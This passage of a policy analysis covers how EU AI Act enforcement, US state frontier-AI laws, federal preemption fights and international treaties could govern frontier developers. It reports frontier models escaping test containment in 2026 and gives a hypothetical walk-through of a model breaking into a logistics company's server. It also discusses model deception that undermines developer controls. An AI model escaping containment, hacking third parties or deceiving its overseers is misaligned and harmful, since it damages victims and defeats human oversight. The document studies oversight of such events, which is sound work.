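In March 2025, several politicians who had negotiated the Act also urged Virkkunen to reject any Code that failed to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy from systemic risks (Benifei and Artigas, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). The letter was at best a partial success, because the final Code still did not make companies assess every risk to fundamental rights.

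The Commission can also change how companies apply the Code without revising it. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) examines a single commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It separates four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and assuring that the work is sound. It then draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to give companies a detailed checklist. A study like this has no legal force, but a company that ignored it would be expected to explain why. Academics and small non-profits can do this kind of work well, and the Code's safety chapter has nine other commitments they could study.

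### The Scientific Panel

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a Scientific Panel that helps enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. The European Union's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024) allows the panel to issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then use its enforcement powers or designate the model as presenting systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

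The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Panel members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but more than half the panel must vote for it, which means 31 people if every seat is filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to act or close the alert.

Outside groups can send evidence to members but cannot issue an alert themselves. If three members ask, the chair may arrange for a hearing where groups can present their evidence. The Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions.

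The scientific panel has already had some influence. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including those they had not made public. At the panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, officials also invited members to propose topics for future work. A researcher with a good idea for a loss-of-control test should approach a member now, while the panel is still deciding what to work on.

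Panel members serve for two years, so the current terms end in mid-2028. The Commission made the first appointments nearly a year after it called for applications. On the same schedule, it would call for applications to the next panel around mid-2027. Employees and contractors of AI providers cannot serve, so academics and people at non-profits have a better chance than usual.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

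The Commission has opened three channels for reporting possible breaches, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Anyone can complain under Article 85 about matters that only the AI Office supervises. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain that its provider has broken the duties in Articles 53 to 55. People who work with AI providers can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

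Advocates may be able to use the complaint channel for companies that build on models, since even a non-profit that offered a free tool built on a frontier model would seem to qualify. It could complain from direct experience that, for example, the model's documentation left out a known danger. A vague complaint that a company is reckless would probably achieve nothing, because the AI Office has few people to follow it up.

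Only whistleblowers can supply evidence of what happens before release. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection law to breaches of the Act. However, that law works through the member states' national laws, and most engineers at frontier developers work in America. An engineer in San Francisco who lost their job after reporting a breach to EU regulators would probably have to rely on American law for protection.

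Advocates can still influence the detailed rules on informants. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Uuk and Eliška Andrš asked the Commission to better protect third parties who give it information. The draft concerns AI systems such as chatbots, but the Office can reuse what it learns from those proceedings in cases about models. Advocates have good reason to read such drafts because few people outside law firms do.

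### An undisclosed break-in, step by step

Suppose that in February 2027 a frontier developer tests a model that it already sells in Europe. During the test, the model breaks into a Dutch logistics company's server. The developer fixes its test environment and tells nobody. One of its engineers saves the logs, and a security researcher working for the Dutch company finds traces of the attack.

| Step | What happens | Where it could stall |
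| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Report | The engineer sends the logs through the whistleblower tool, and the researcher contacts a panel member | The engineer fears dismissal, or the Office has nobody free to study the logs |
| 2. Draft alert | Panel members examine the researcher's evidence | They cannot see the engineer's logs unless the Office shares them |
| 3. Vote | At least 31 of the 60 members back an alert | Members doubt that one break-in shows a risk to the whole Union |
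| 4. Decision | The AI Office has two weeks to act or close the alert | The Office closes it, or asks for more evidence, which stops the clock |
| 5. Information request (Article 91) | The Commission demands the test records and risk assessment | The company claims the research exemption or answers as narrowly as it can |
| 6. Evaluation (Article 92) | Officials or outside experts test the model and the company's containment | Qualified evaluators are busy or have worked for the company |
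| 7. Order (Article 93) | The Commission tells the company to isolate and monitor its tests | The company offers weaker commitments or goes to court |

The AI Office could send an information request the day after the engineer's report, without going through the panel. An alert matters most when the Office is slow or reluctant, because it records the view of more than 30 experts and forces the Office to decide.

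That decision is also where the case could most easily end. The Office does not have to give reasons for closing an alert, but it must give the panel reasons when it refuses to ask a company for documents on the panel's behalf. It must also regularly report such requests to the AI Board, which represents the member states. Advocates could ask the Commission to apply the same rule to alerts, or ask the panel to commit in its rules of procedure to announcing how many of its alerts the Office has closed.

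The panel would also find it hard to check the story for itself. To get the developer's documents, it needs a rapporteur (a member whom officials appoint to lead a task), authorisation from a third of the panel, and the Office's agreement that the request is necessary and proportionate. Members are paid for work the Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. Outside groups can help most here by giving the panel a file that needs little further work, with dated logs, a technical explanation of how the model got in, and a reason to think it could happen again elsewhere in Europe.

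The order would come after about 22 weeks if the Office took two weeks, the panel four, the company four to answer, the evaluators eight and the Commission four to settle the measures. That is optimistic. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and the Commission was still assessing its answers in early December. If a company denied everything, a year seems more realistic, and by then it would probably have replaced the model. The order would still be worth having, because better containment would also apply to the next model.

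### The threshold, standards and the Advisory Forum

When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, it considers criteria listed in Annex XIII of the Act, such as the model's size, training data and number of users. Designation could matter for small models trained on the output of larger ones, since they may be dangerous even if training them took little computing power. An outside group could run the same biology or hacking tests on a small model and on one above the threshold, then send the results to the Scientific Panel. Designation would add little for the developers that worry safety advocates most, because their models are already well above the threshold.

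The greater danger is that the Commission raises the threshold. To block this, Parliament would need a majority of all its members, 361 of the 720, normally within three months. Before the Commission acts, advocates would need to have listed the models whose developers would lose their duties, because it would be too late to start afterwards.

New standards need a request from the Commission under Article 40, and the Commission must consult the Advisory Forum while preparing it. The first high-risk standard was published 41 months after the first request. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would produce a first standard in June 2030. Advocates may not want to hurry this, because meeting a standard brings a presumption of compliance, so a weak standard would be worse than none. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), civil society groups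 complained that industry heavily influences the standards process and was mainly to blame for its delays. A request limited to protecting model weights would carry the least risk.

The Advisory Forum brings companies and civil society together to advise the Commission and the AI Board. Applications closed in September 2025, but by 29 April 2026 the AI Office had still not announced its members. Civil society groups complained about the delay in a letter that the non-profit law centre ECNL (2026) published, and that Statewatch also published as *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. They said they had trouble planning staff and money without a start date, and they asked for ways to take part outside the Forum.

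Uuk reports that at the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November, the AI Office briefed members on enforcement and the automation of AI research, and members considered AI companions and AI agents as topics for advice. Safety groups have an interest in agents. But the Forum only gives advice, and half of its leadership now represents commercial members, so any common position is likely to be mild.

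### Courts and scheduled reviews

If the Commission fines a company, the company can take the dispute over the research exemption to the Court of Justice, and a non-profit can then ask to intervene in support of the Commission. The non-profit must apply within six weeks of the official notice of the case and show an interest in the result. It could supply technical evidence about how developers contain their models, a subject judges are unlikely to know much about.

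If the Commission does nothing, a non-profit has little chance of suing it successfully, because EU law generally lets private parties challenge only decisions that concern them directly and individually. A victim such as the Dutch logistics company would have a better chance by suing the developer in a national court, which could then ask the Court of Justice to interpret the Act. The Court typically takes more than a year to answer. Advocates could look for a victim willing to bring such a case and help pay for it, though a badly chosen case could produce the narrow reading they fear.

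Advocates can complain about the AI Office's conduct to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration in EU institutions but cannot overrule them. Corporate Europe Observatory has filed such a complaint about an alleged conflict of interest at the Office, according to EDRi's letter.

Article 112 of the Act as adopted in 2024 also schedules reviews. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. A year later, it must report on the Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it. Officials will start gathering evidence well before then. Someone should start keeping a public record of every alert, request and delay now, because the Commission will otherwise judge its own performance mostly from its own files.

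### What groups and lawmakers are asking for

The most prominent recent demand came in an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, published the letter in November 2026, joined by two members of Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow up its information requests with every power it has, up to removing models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare, such as how much computing power they used or how a model scored on a test. They ask the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. They argue that these measures would also benefit European companies.

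The request for checks deserves the most attention. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations, just under the threshold. If its data-centre records showed ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, running at full speed for 20 days, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^25, and the developer would have to meet all the duties in Article 55. Today the Commission would have to ask for those records and find someone able to interpret them.

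National leaders are the right people to ask for this because it takes money and they are negotiating the budget. They are less useful for getting the Commission to act against a particular company, since they do not decide individual cases, but they could make such action easier by promising to support the Commission if Washington retaliated. An earlier letter, in July, asked the AI Office itself to use its powers as soon as concerns arose, and the AI Office was the better recipient for that request.

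*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) starts from a different concern, arguing that Europe needs guaranteed access to the most capable AI systems. It focuses on access to foreign systems because building a European one would be extremely expensive. Safety is one of its three main themes, alongside access and economic strength. Experts wrote it in a personal capacity, without funding from companies or governments, and one of them presented it to the AI Board on 18 November. This shows that an independent group can get a hearing from the member states within a few months.

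The focus on access could either help or hurt safety. A government that depends on an American model may hesitate to support an order that takes that model off the market. But a contract that guarantees access could include rights to test the model and learn about incidents, and a developer might accept these terms more readily as part of a sale than as a regulator's demand. Advocates who help write such contracts may secure rights that would take the AI Office years to obtain.

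In a debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members of Parliament called for a new liability law to replace the directive that the Commission withdrew. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

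A law of that kind would fill the gap left by a narrow reading of the AI Act. The Dutch logistics company could claim its losses without waiting for the AI Office, whether or not the test was exempt research. Since developers would have to pay for break-ins in Europe, they would have a reason to contain their models in California.

The obstacle is the Commission, which alone can propose such a law. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal in the same debate. The centre-right is mostly opposed. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, said that those calling for more regulation were living on "a completely different planet", though Voss, from the same political group, thinks the Commission has neglected liability. For now, advocates' time is probably best spent collecting cases in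 which victims of AI incidents could not get compensation, since these might persuade the Commission that agreement is now possible.

### The risk of reopening the Act

The cleanest way to cover internal deployment would be to add an article on it, but many of the Act's supporters oppose any amendment. According to EDRi, 52 experts, academics and organisations signed the July 2025 letter opposing any delay or reopening of the Act. They feared that companies and governments would use a reopening to cut the text.

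The Omnibus partly proved them right. During the negotiations, the Commission, Parliament and the Council all took positions that would have seriously weakened the oversight powers of bodies that protect fundamental rights, according to EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026). Advocates could not count on Parliament to defend those powers against the other two institutions.

But the duties on frontier developers were not weakened, and the break-ins have made it harder to argue in public for weaker rules. Someone who thinks the Act does not cover the most dangerous stage of development can reasonably question whether it contains much worth protecting.

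Whether reopening the Act is worthwhile depends on the odds of gaining or losing duties and on how valuable those duties are. Suppose reopening gives a 20% chance of adding a duty on internal deployment and a 10% chance of losing Article 55. It is then worthwhile only if the new duty would be more than half as valuable as Article 55. If the chance of losing Article 55 were 30%, the new duty would have to be more than one and a half times as valuable. Good guidance would make reopening less attractive, because it could achieve part of the same result without the risk.

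Given the politics at the end of 2026, the odds look poor. The 59 leaders who wrote in October listed "Simplification over Suffocation" as their first priority, and the centre-right says the EU already has all the AI rules it needs. Advocates would do better to press for broad guidance and a liability law, neither of which requires reopening the Act. But the Commission's fitness check of its digital laws could reopen the text anyway, so advocates should have an article on internal deployment drafted and members of Parliament ready to propose it.

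## US state law as an alternative route

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois each signed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. The AI Act, by contrast, took more than three years to get from proposal to publication. Advocates who want enforceable duties on American companies may get them faster through state legislatures than through the EU.

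### How a state can bind a frontier developer

Most leading Western developers are headquartered in the United States, many in California, so American courts can easily reach them. A state can also regulate companies based elsewhere that do business there. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

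New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A developer could avoid it only by keeping its model out of New York, which has nearly 20 million people and much of the American financial industry. This is the market-access logic of the Brussels effect applied within one country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have in effect set a national standard, since developers offer their models nationwide.

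The laws' main duties still exclude some developers. They apply only to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Google DeepMind qualifies through Alphabet, but a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would not, however dangerous its model. It would have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about any model it releases and reporting serious incidents. But the penalty clauses cover only large developers, so it would face no fine under those clauses for ignoring these duties.

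State laws are harder to enforce against Chinese developers. If a New York company downloads and runs a large Chinese model, the model operates in New York, so the state's law formally applies, but the attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a developer with no American assets. All three laws also exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so a military project could fall outside them, as it could fall outside the AI Act.

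### The state laws beside the EU duties

The table compares the EU's duties with the statutes in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; safety duties normally above 10^25 FLOPs | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOPs; main duties only with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
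| Safety framework | Required by the Code, not expressly by the Act | Must publish and follow one | Must publish and follow one | Must publish and follow one from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case |
| Independent audits | None in the Act; outside evaluation in the Code, with exceptions | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
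| Whistleblowers | Protection through member states' laws | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel | Nothing in this law | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel |
| Internal use | Disputed under the Act; covered by the Code | Framework must cover it; summaries to the state, normally every three months | Same as California | Same summaries; framework must cover it from 2028 |
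| Regulator's powers | Demand information, test models, restrict them | Receive reports; attorney general can sue | Receive reports and write further reporting rules; attorney general can sue | Receive reports and redacted audits; attorney general can sue |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
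| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

All three state laws make it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. The attorney general only has to prove that the company promised a safety measure and didn't carry it out, not that the measure was inadequate. As in Europe, this gives companies a reason to promise little.

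### Where the states require more

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Advocates also wanted them in California and New York, but legislators dropped them from both states' bills, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, then post a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days.

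The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and public reports, and assesses its internal controls. An audit can therefore catch a company that skips its promised tests or exceeds its own risk limits, but not one that sets those limits too high. The first audit reports may still arrive in time for the general review of the AI Act in 2029, when advocates could use them to argue for audits in the EU.

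The states also have clearer rules on internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. This applies whether or not the model has been placed on a market. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months, though in California it can choose another "reasonable" schedule. The duty covers only summaries, so officials will learn little from a company whose assessments are thin.

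California and Illinois protect employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Both states require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as going further than California's. In California, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

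These whistleblower protections do not help the AI Office much. California's frontier law covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect staff who report to the AI Office. Governments could instead share reports with each other. The bodies that California's law allows to receive incident reports are all American, but New York's regulator may, at its discretion, pass reports to "other governmental entities". That phrase could cover the AI Office, and advocates could ask New York to arrange to share reports with it.

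### Where the states require less

None of the three laws lets officials test a model or keep one off the market. Reports in California go to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and those in Illinois go to the state's emergency management agency. Illinois receives even the audit in redacted form, while the AI Office receives signatories' frameworks unredacted.

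New York comes closest to having a specialised regulator. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider requiring more information from developers, such as what they learned after an incident, so it can raise some requirements without new legislation. New York and Illinois also make large developers pay for administering the law, which is better than the AI Office's dependence on the EU budget.

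The fines are much smaller than European ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for Google or Microsoft. A developer that cared only about money could treat a single fine as a business expense. It might worry more about bad publicity, several violations at once, or private lawsuits that used the violation as evidence, though none of the three laws creates a new right for victims to sue.

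The reporting deadlines are also less strict than they look, because few events trigger them. In all three states, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must report deception that injures nobody only if the model used it to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the Code, a signatory must report stolen weights within five days even if nobody gets hurt.

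The break-ins disclosed in July 2026 show the difference. Anthropic's models got out because of the company's setup error, apparently without deceiving it, and nobody seems to have been injured. California's law therefore probably did not require an incident report. OpenAI has a weaker case for not reporting because its models escaped from a closed environment, but its lawyers could argue that hacking through a barrier is not deception. Both events might still belong in the regular summaries on internal risk, if the companies had assessed them there.

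### Attempts to override state law

Congress could override all three laws with a single statute, because federal law can displace state law through preemption. California's act expressly gives way when preempted. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were circulating similar language that November, but Congress did not enact it.

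On 11 December 2025, President Trump instead issued an executive order telling the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The attorney general set up the task force the following January, complaining in a memo about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026).

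An order like this does not cancel any state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must first refer a law to the task force, then the Justice Department must sue, and a court must block the law.

The first target was Colorado's law on discrimination by AI, the only state AI law named in the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the federal government soon joined. This appears to have been the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional right to equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes. That argument does not obviously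 apply to a law about bioweapons and escaped models.

The lawsuit may still have helped weaken Colorado's law, which the state replaced in May, before any court had ruled. The new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Colorado had already postponed the law once for its own reasons, so the suit was probably not the only cause. But a state facing an expensive case over its frontier law might also prefer to weaken it.

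In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried another argument, proposing a policy statement under which federal rules could implicitly displace a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the Commission has no authority to preempt state law. The target was again a discrimination law. A more plausible challenge to the frontier laws would be that compulsory safety reports violate developers' freedom of speech. New York's and California's laws have clauses meant to keep the rest of each law in force if such a challenge succeeded against one duty.

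Neither the threat of lawsuits nor the possible loss of broadband money has stopped the frontier laws so far. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois passed its law seven months later. New York did narrow its law, but mainly to match California's. Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she signed amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

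### A federal law as the successor

A federal law could also replace the state laws with something stronger. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a role for independent verification organisations (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), but it would have preempted state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was so sweeping.

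The sponsors narrowed the proposal, and on 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would let a federal official restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state has, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

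The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Depending on how "new" is read, the bill might protect existing state laws and only prevent other states from following them, or it might block the Illinois audits, which have not begun. States would keep their general laws and their rules on how companies use AI.

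On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would displace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. If Congress required incident reports within seven days and did not mention audits, a floor would preserve the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois and the Illinois audit requirement, but replace California's 15-day deadline. A federal ceiling would apply the seven-day deadline everywhere and end the audit requirement. Trahan's version would let states keep experimenting, though courts would have to decide which of two different rules is stricter.

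Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more demanding federal duties in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The AI Office has no power to block training, and the waiting period would also regulate internal use, where the AI Act's reach is disputed.

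David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would use regulation to its own advantage. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic could afford permanent evaluators more easily than a start-up could. But a revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would remove much of that advantage, and the waiting period would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. People who want AI development to stop will object that Amodei opposes a general pause.

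The November 2026 midterms made Congress less likely to override state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so a bill that only abolished state rules would have little chance. But to pass a law of their own, they will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Trump's opposition to AI regulation is a serious obstacle, though Bullock noticed a marked change in how administration officials talked about AI risk after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Smith doesn't expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws. If advocates do lose those laws, it will probably be through a bargain in which Democrats trade some state powers for new federal duties, and whether that leaves advocates worse off overall will depend on the duties.

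### What the states took from Europe

Most of the evidence suggests that the state laws drew on American sources rather than the AI Act, which weakens the case for counting them among the benefits of advocates' work in Brussels. The legislative findings in SB 53 cite a working group the governor had convened and a report on frontier AI he had recently released. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also traces key parts of the law to that group. Three American organisations, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The 10^26 threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI rather than the one in the AI Act.

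SB 53 and the Code both rely on safety frameworks, incident reports and protection of model weights. These similarities don't show that one copied the other, because both build on frameworks that developers had already adopted voluntarily. California's legislators acknowledged those voluntary frameworks in their findings, but wanted a law because not all developers reported consistently.

One phrase, California's definition of a foundation model, probably did come from Europe. It describes a model that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 used almost the same words. They may have reached California through another bill or report. New York and Illinois then copied them. The EU dropped the definition from the final AI Act.

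Copying between the states is much easier to see. New York and Illinois repeat whole definitions from California's law, SB 53, and New York also repeats some of its findings. Governor Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, compared it to the safeguards that governments had built for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. The law firm Cooley likens the Illinois audits to those in the EU's Digital Services Act, but also to a South Carolina law on children's online safety, and a lawyer's comparison is weak evidence of what legislators had in mind.

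None of the three laws accepts compliance with EU rules in place of its own. California and New York may let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that Illinois may accept a federal standard for the whole law, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. European rules could have a smaller influence in California, where a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, and must consider thresholds in international standards when it does. Advocates could therefore submit evidence from Europe on models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs.

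A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, does give European rules a formal role. A developer would not be liable for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused $1 billion of damage, if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published and followed a safety protocol. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

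This would give American developers another reason to sign the Code, but people harmed by their models could lose the right to compensation. A state could recognise European compliance without limiting liability by accepting a copy of the Model Report that a signatory sends to the AI Office. State officials would then see the company's detailed safety case, which none of the three state laws now gives them the right to demand.

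## International agreements as an alternative route

Both the AI Act and the American state laws exclude military projects and can do little about a Chinese developer that sells nothing in their markets. To close these gaps, governments would have to promise each other to control AI development on their own territory.

### What an agreement could add

A treaty binds states, which must then regulate their companies. If China joined one that required safety tests for the most capable models, Chinese officials would have to impose those tests on Chinese developers, including those with no European customers. A treaty can also cover a government's own projects. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, inspectors visit both military sites and private factories.

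An agreement could also reduce the fear that restraint benefits rivals. Suppose a government gains G by holding back if its rival does too, and loses L by holding back if its rival presses ahead. If r is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worthwhile when

rG > (1 − r)L, which means r > L / (G + L)

If L is four times G, the government has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will stop. A European or Californian law cannot make the US government that sure about a programme in China, but inspections might. Some governments may prefer to continue even if their rival stops. In that case G is negative, and an agreement would need penalties or rewards as well as inspections.

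### Why treaties are slow

The EU can pass a law like the AI Act over a member government's objection, but a treaty binds only the states that choose to join it. The countries whose participation matters most, such as the United States and China, can therefore demand the largest concessions.

After the United States signs a treaty, the Senate has to approve it by a two-thirds vote, or 67 senators if all 100 vote. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can usually withdraw from them. Even after joining a treaty, most countries need a domestic law before a regulator can fine a company for breaking the treaty's rules.

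Checking compliance is also harder for AI than for missiles. A hundred thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under twelve days. An inspector who visited every three months could easily miss it. Reliable checks would need continuous records from data centres, and companies and governments prefer to keep those records secret. A finished model would also be easy to hide, because it can fit on a few hard drives.

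Voluntary bodies are much quicker to set up. In September 2024 a UN advisory group recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue, and the UN launched the dialogue a year later, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. But the resolution that established them isn't binding, as BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* points out.

### What exists and what governments have proposed

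| Instrument or proposal | Does it bind anyone? | Status in early December 2026 | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, states that ratify it | Open for signature since September 2024 | Signed in 2024, not ratified | Took no part in the negotiations |
| US-China incident channel | No, a political promise | Agreed in September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
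| G7 Hiroshima Process | No | Voluntary code for developers since 2023 | Helped write it | Not a G7 member |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | Both exist | Opposes UN governance of AI | Supports a UN role |
| Finnish-Norwegian call for an international institution | No | Open to more signatures | Has not signed | Has not signed |
| Canada's Technology Stability Board | Undecided | Not set up | Rejects global governance of AI | Has agreed with Canada only to cooperate more |
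| Britain's Manchester Compact | Undecided | Planned for 2027 | Rejects global governance of AI, and could block it in the G20 | Could also block it in the G20 |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | Undecided | China is building it up | Opposes multilateral AI governance | Proposed it |

Only the Council of Europe convention can create legal duties today, and it asks little of frontier developers.

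### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its committee on AI began work in 2019 and published a draft treaty in December 2023 that covered public and private uses of AI, according to Almada and Radu. The United States, an observer, wanted the treaty limited to public bodies, while the EU wanted it to cover companies too.

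The final text, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is a compromise. A state that ratifies it must apply its principles to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. The state must also address risks from other companies, but it can do so either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". A government could argue that voluntary guidelines are enough, so ratification might impose no new duties on frontier developers.

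The convention also excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover an agent that escapes during testing and breaks into a hospital's records. The AI Act does not clearly cover such a case, because of its research exemption.

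The convention's reach outside Europe is uneven. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts eleven non-member states among the negotiators. Five were Latin American and the others were rich countries. None were from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. The convention therefore does nothing about Chinese developers, the main group that EU and state law cannot reach.

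### The proposals of 2026

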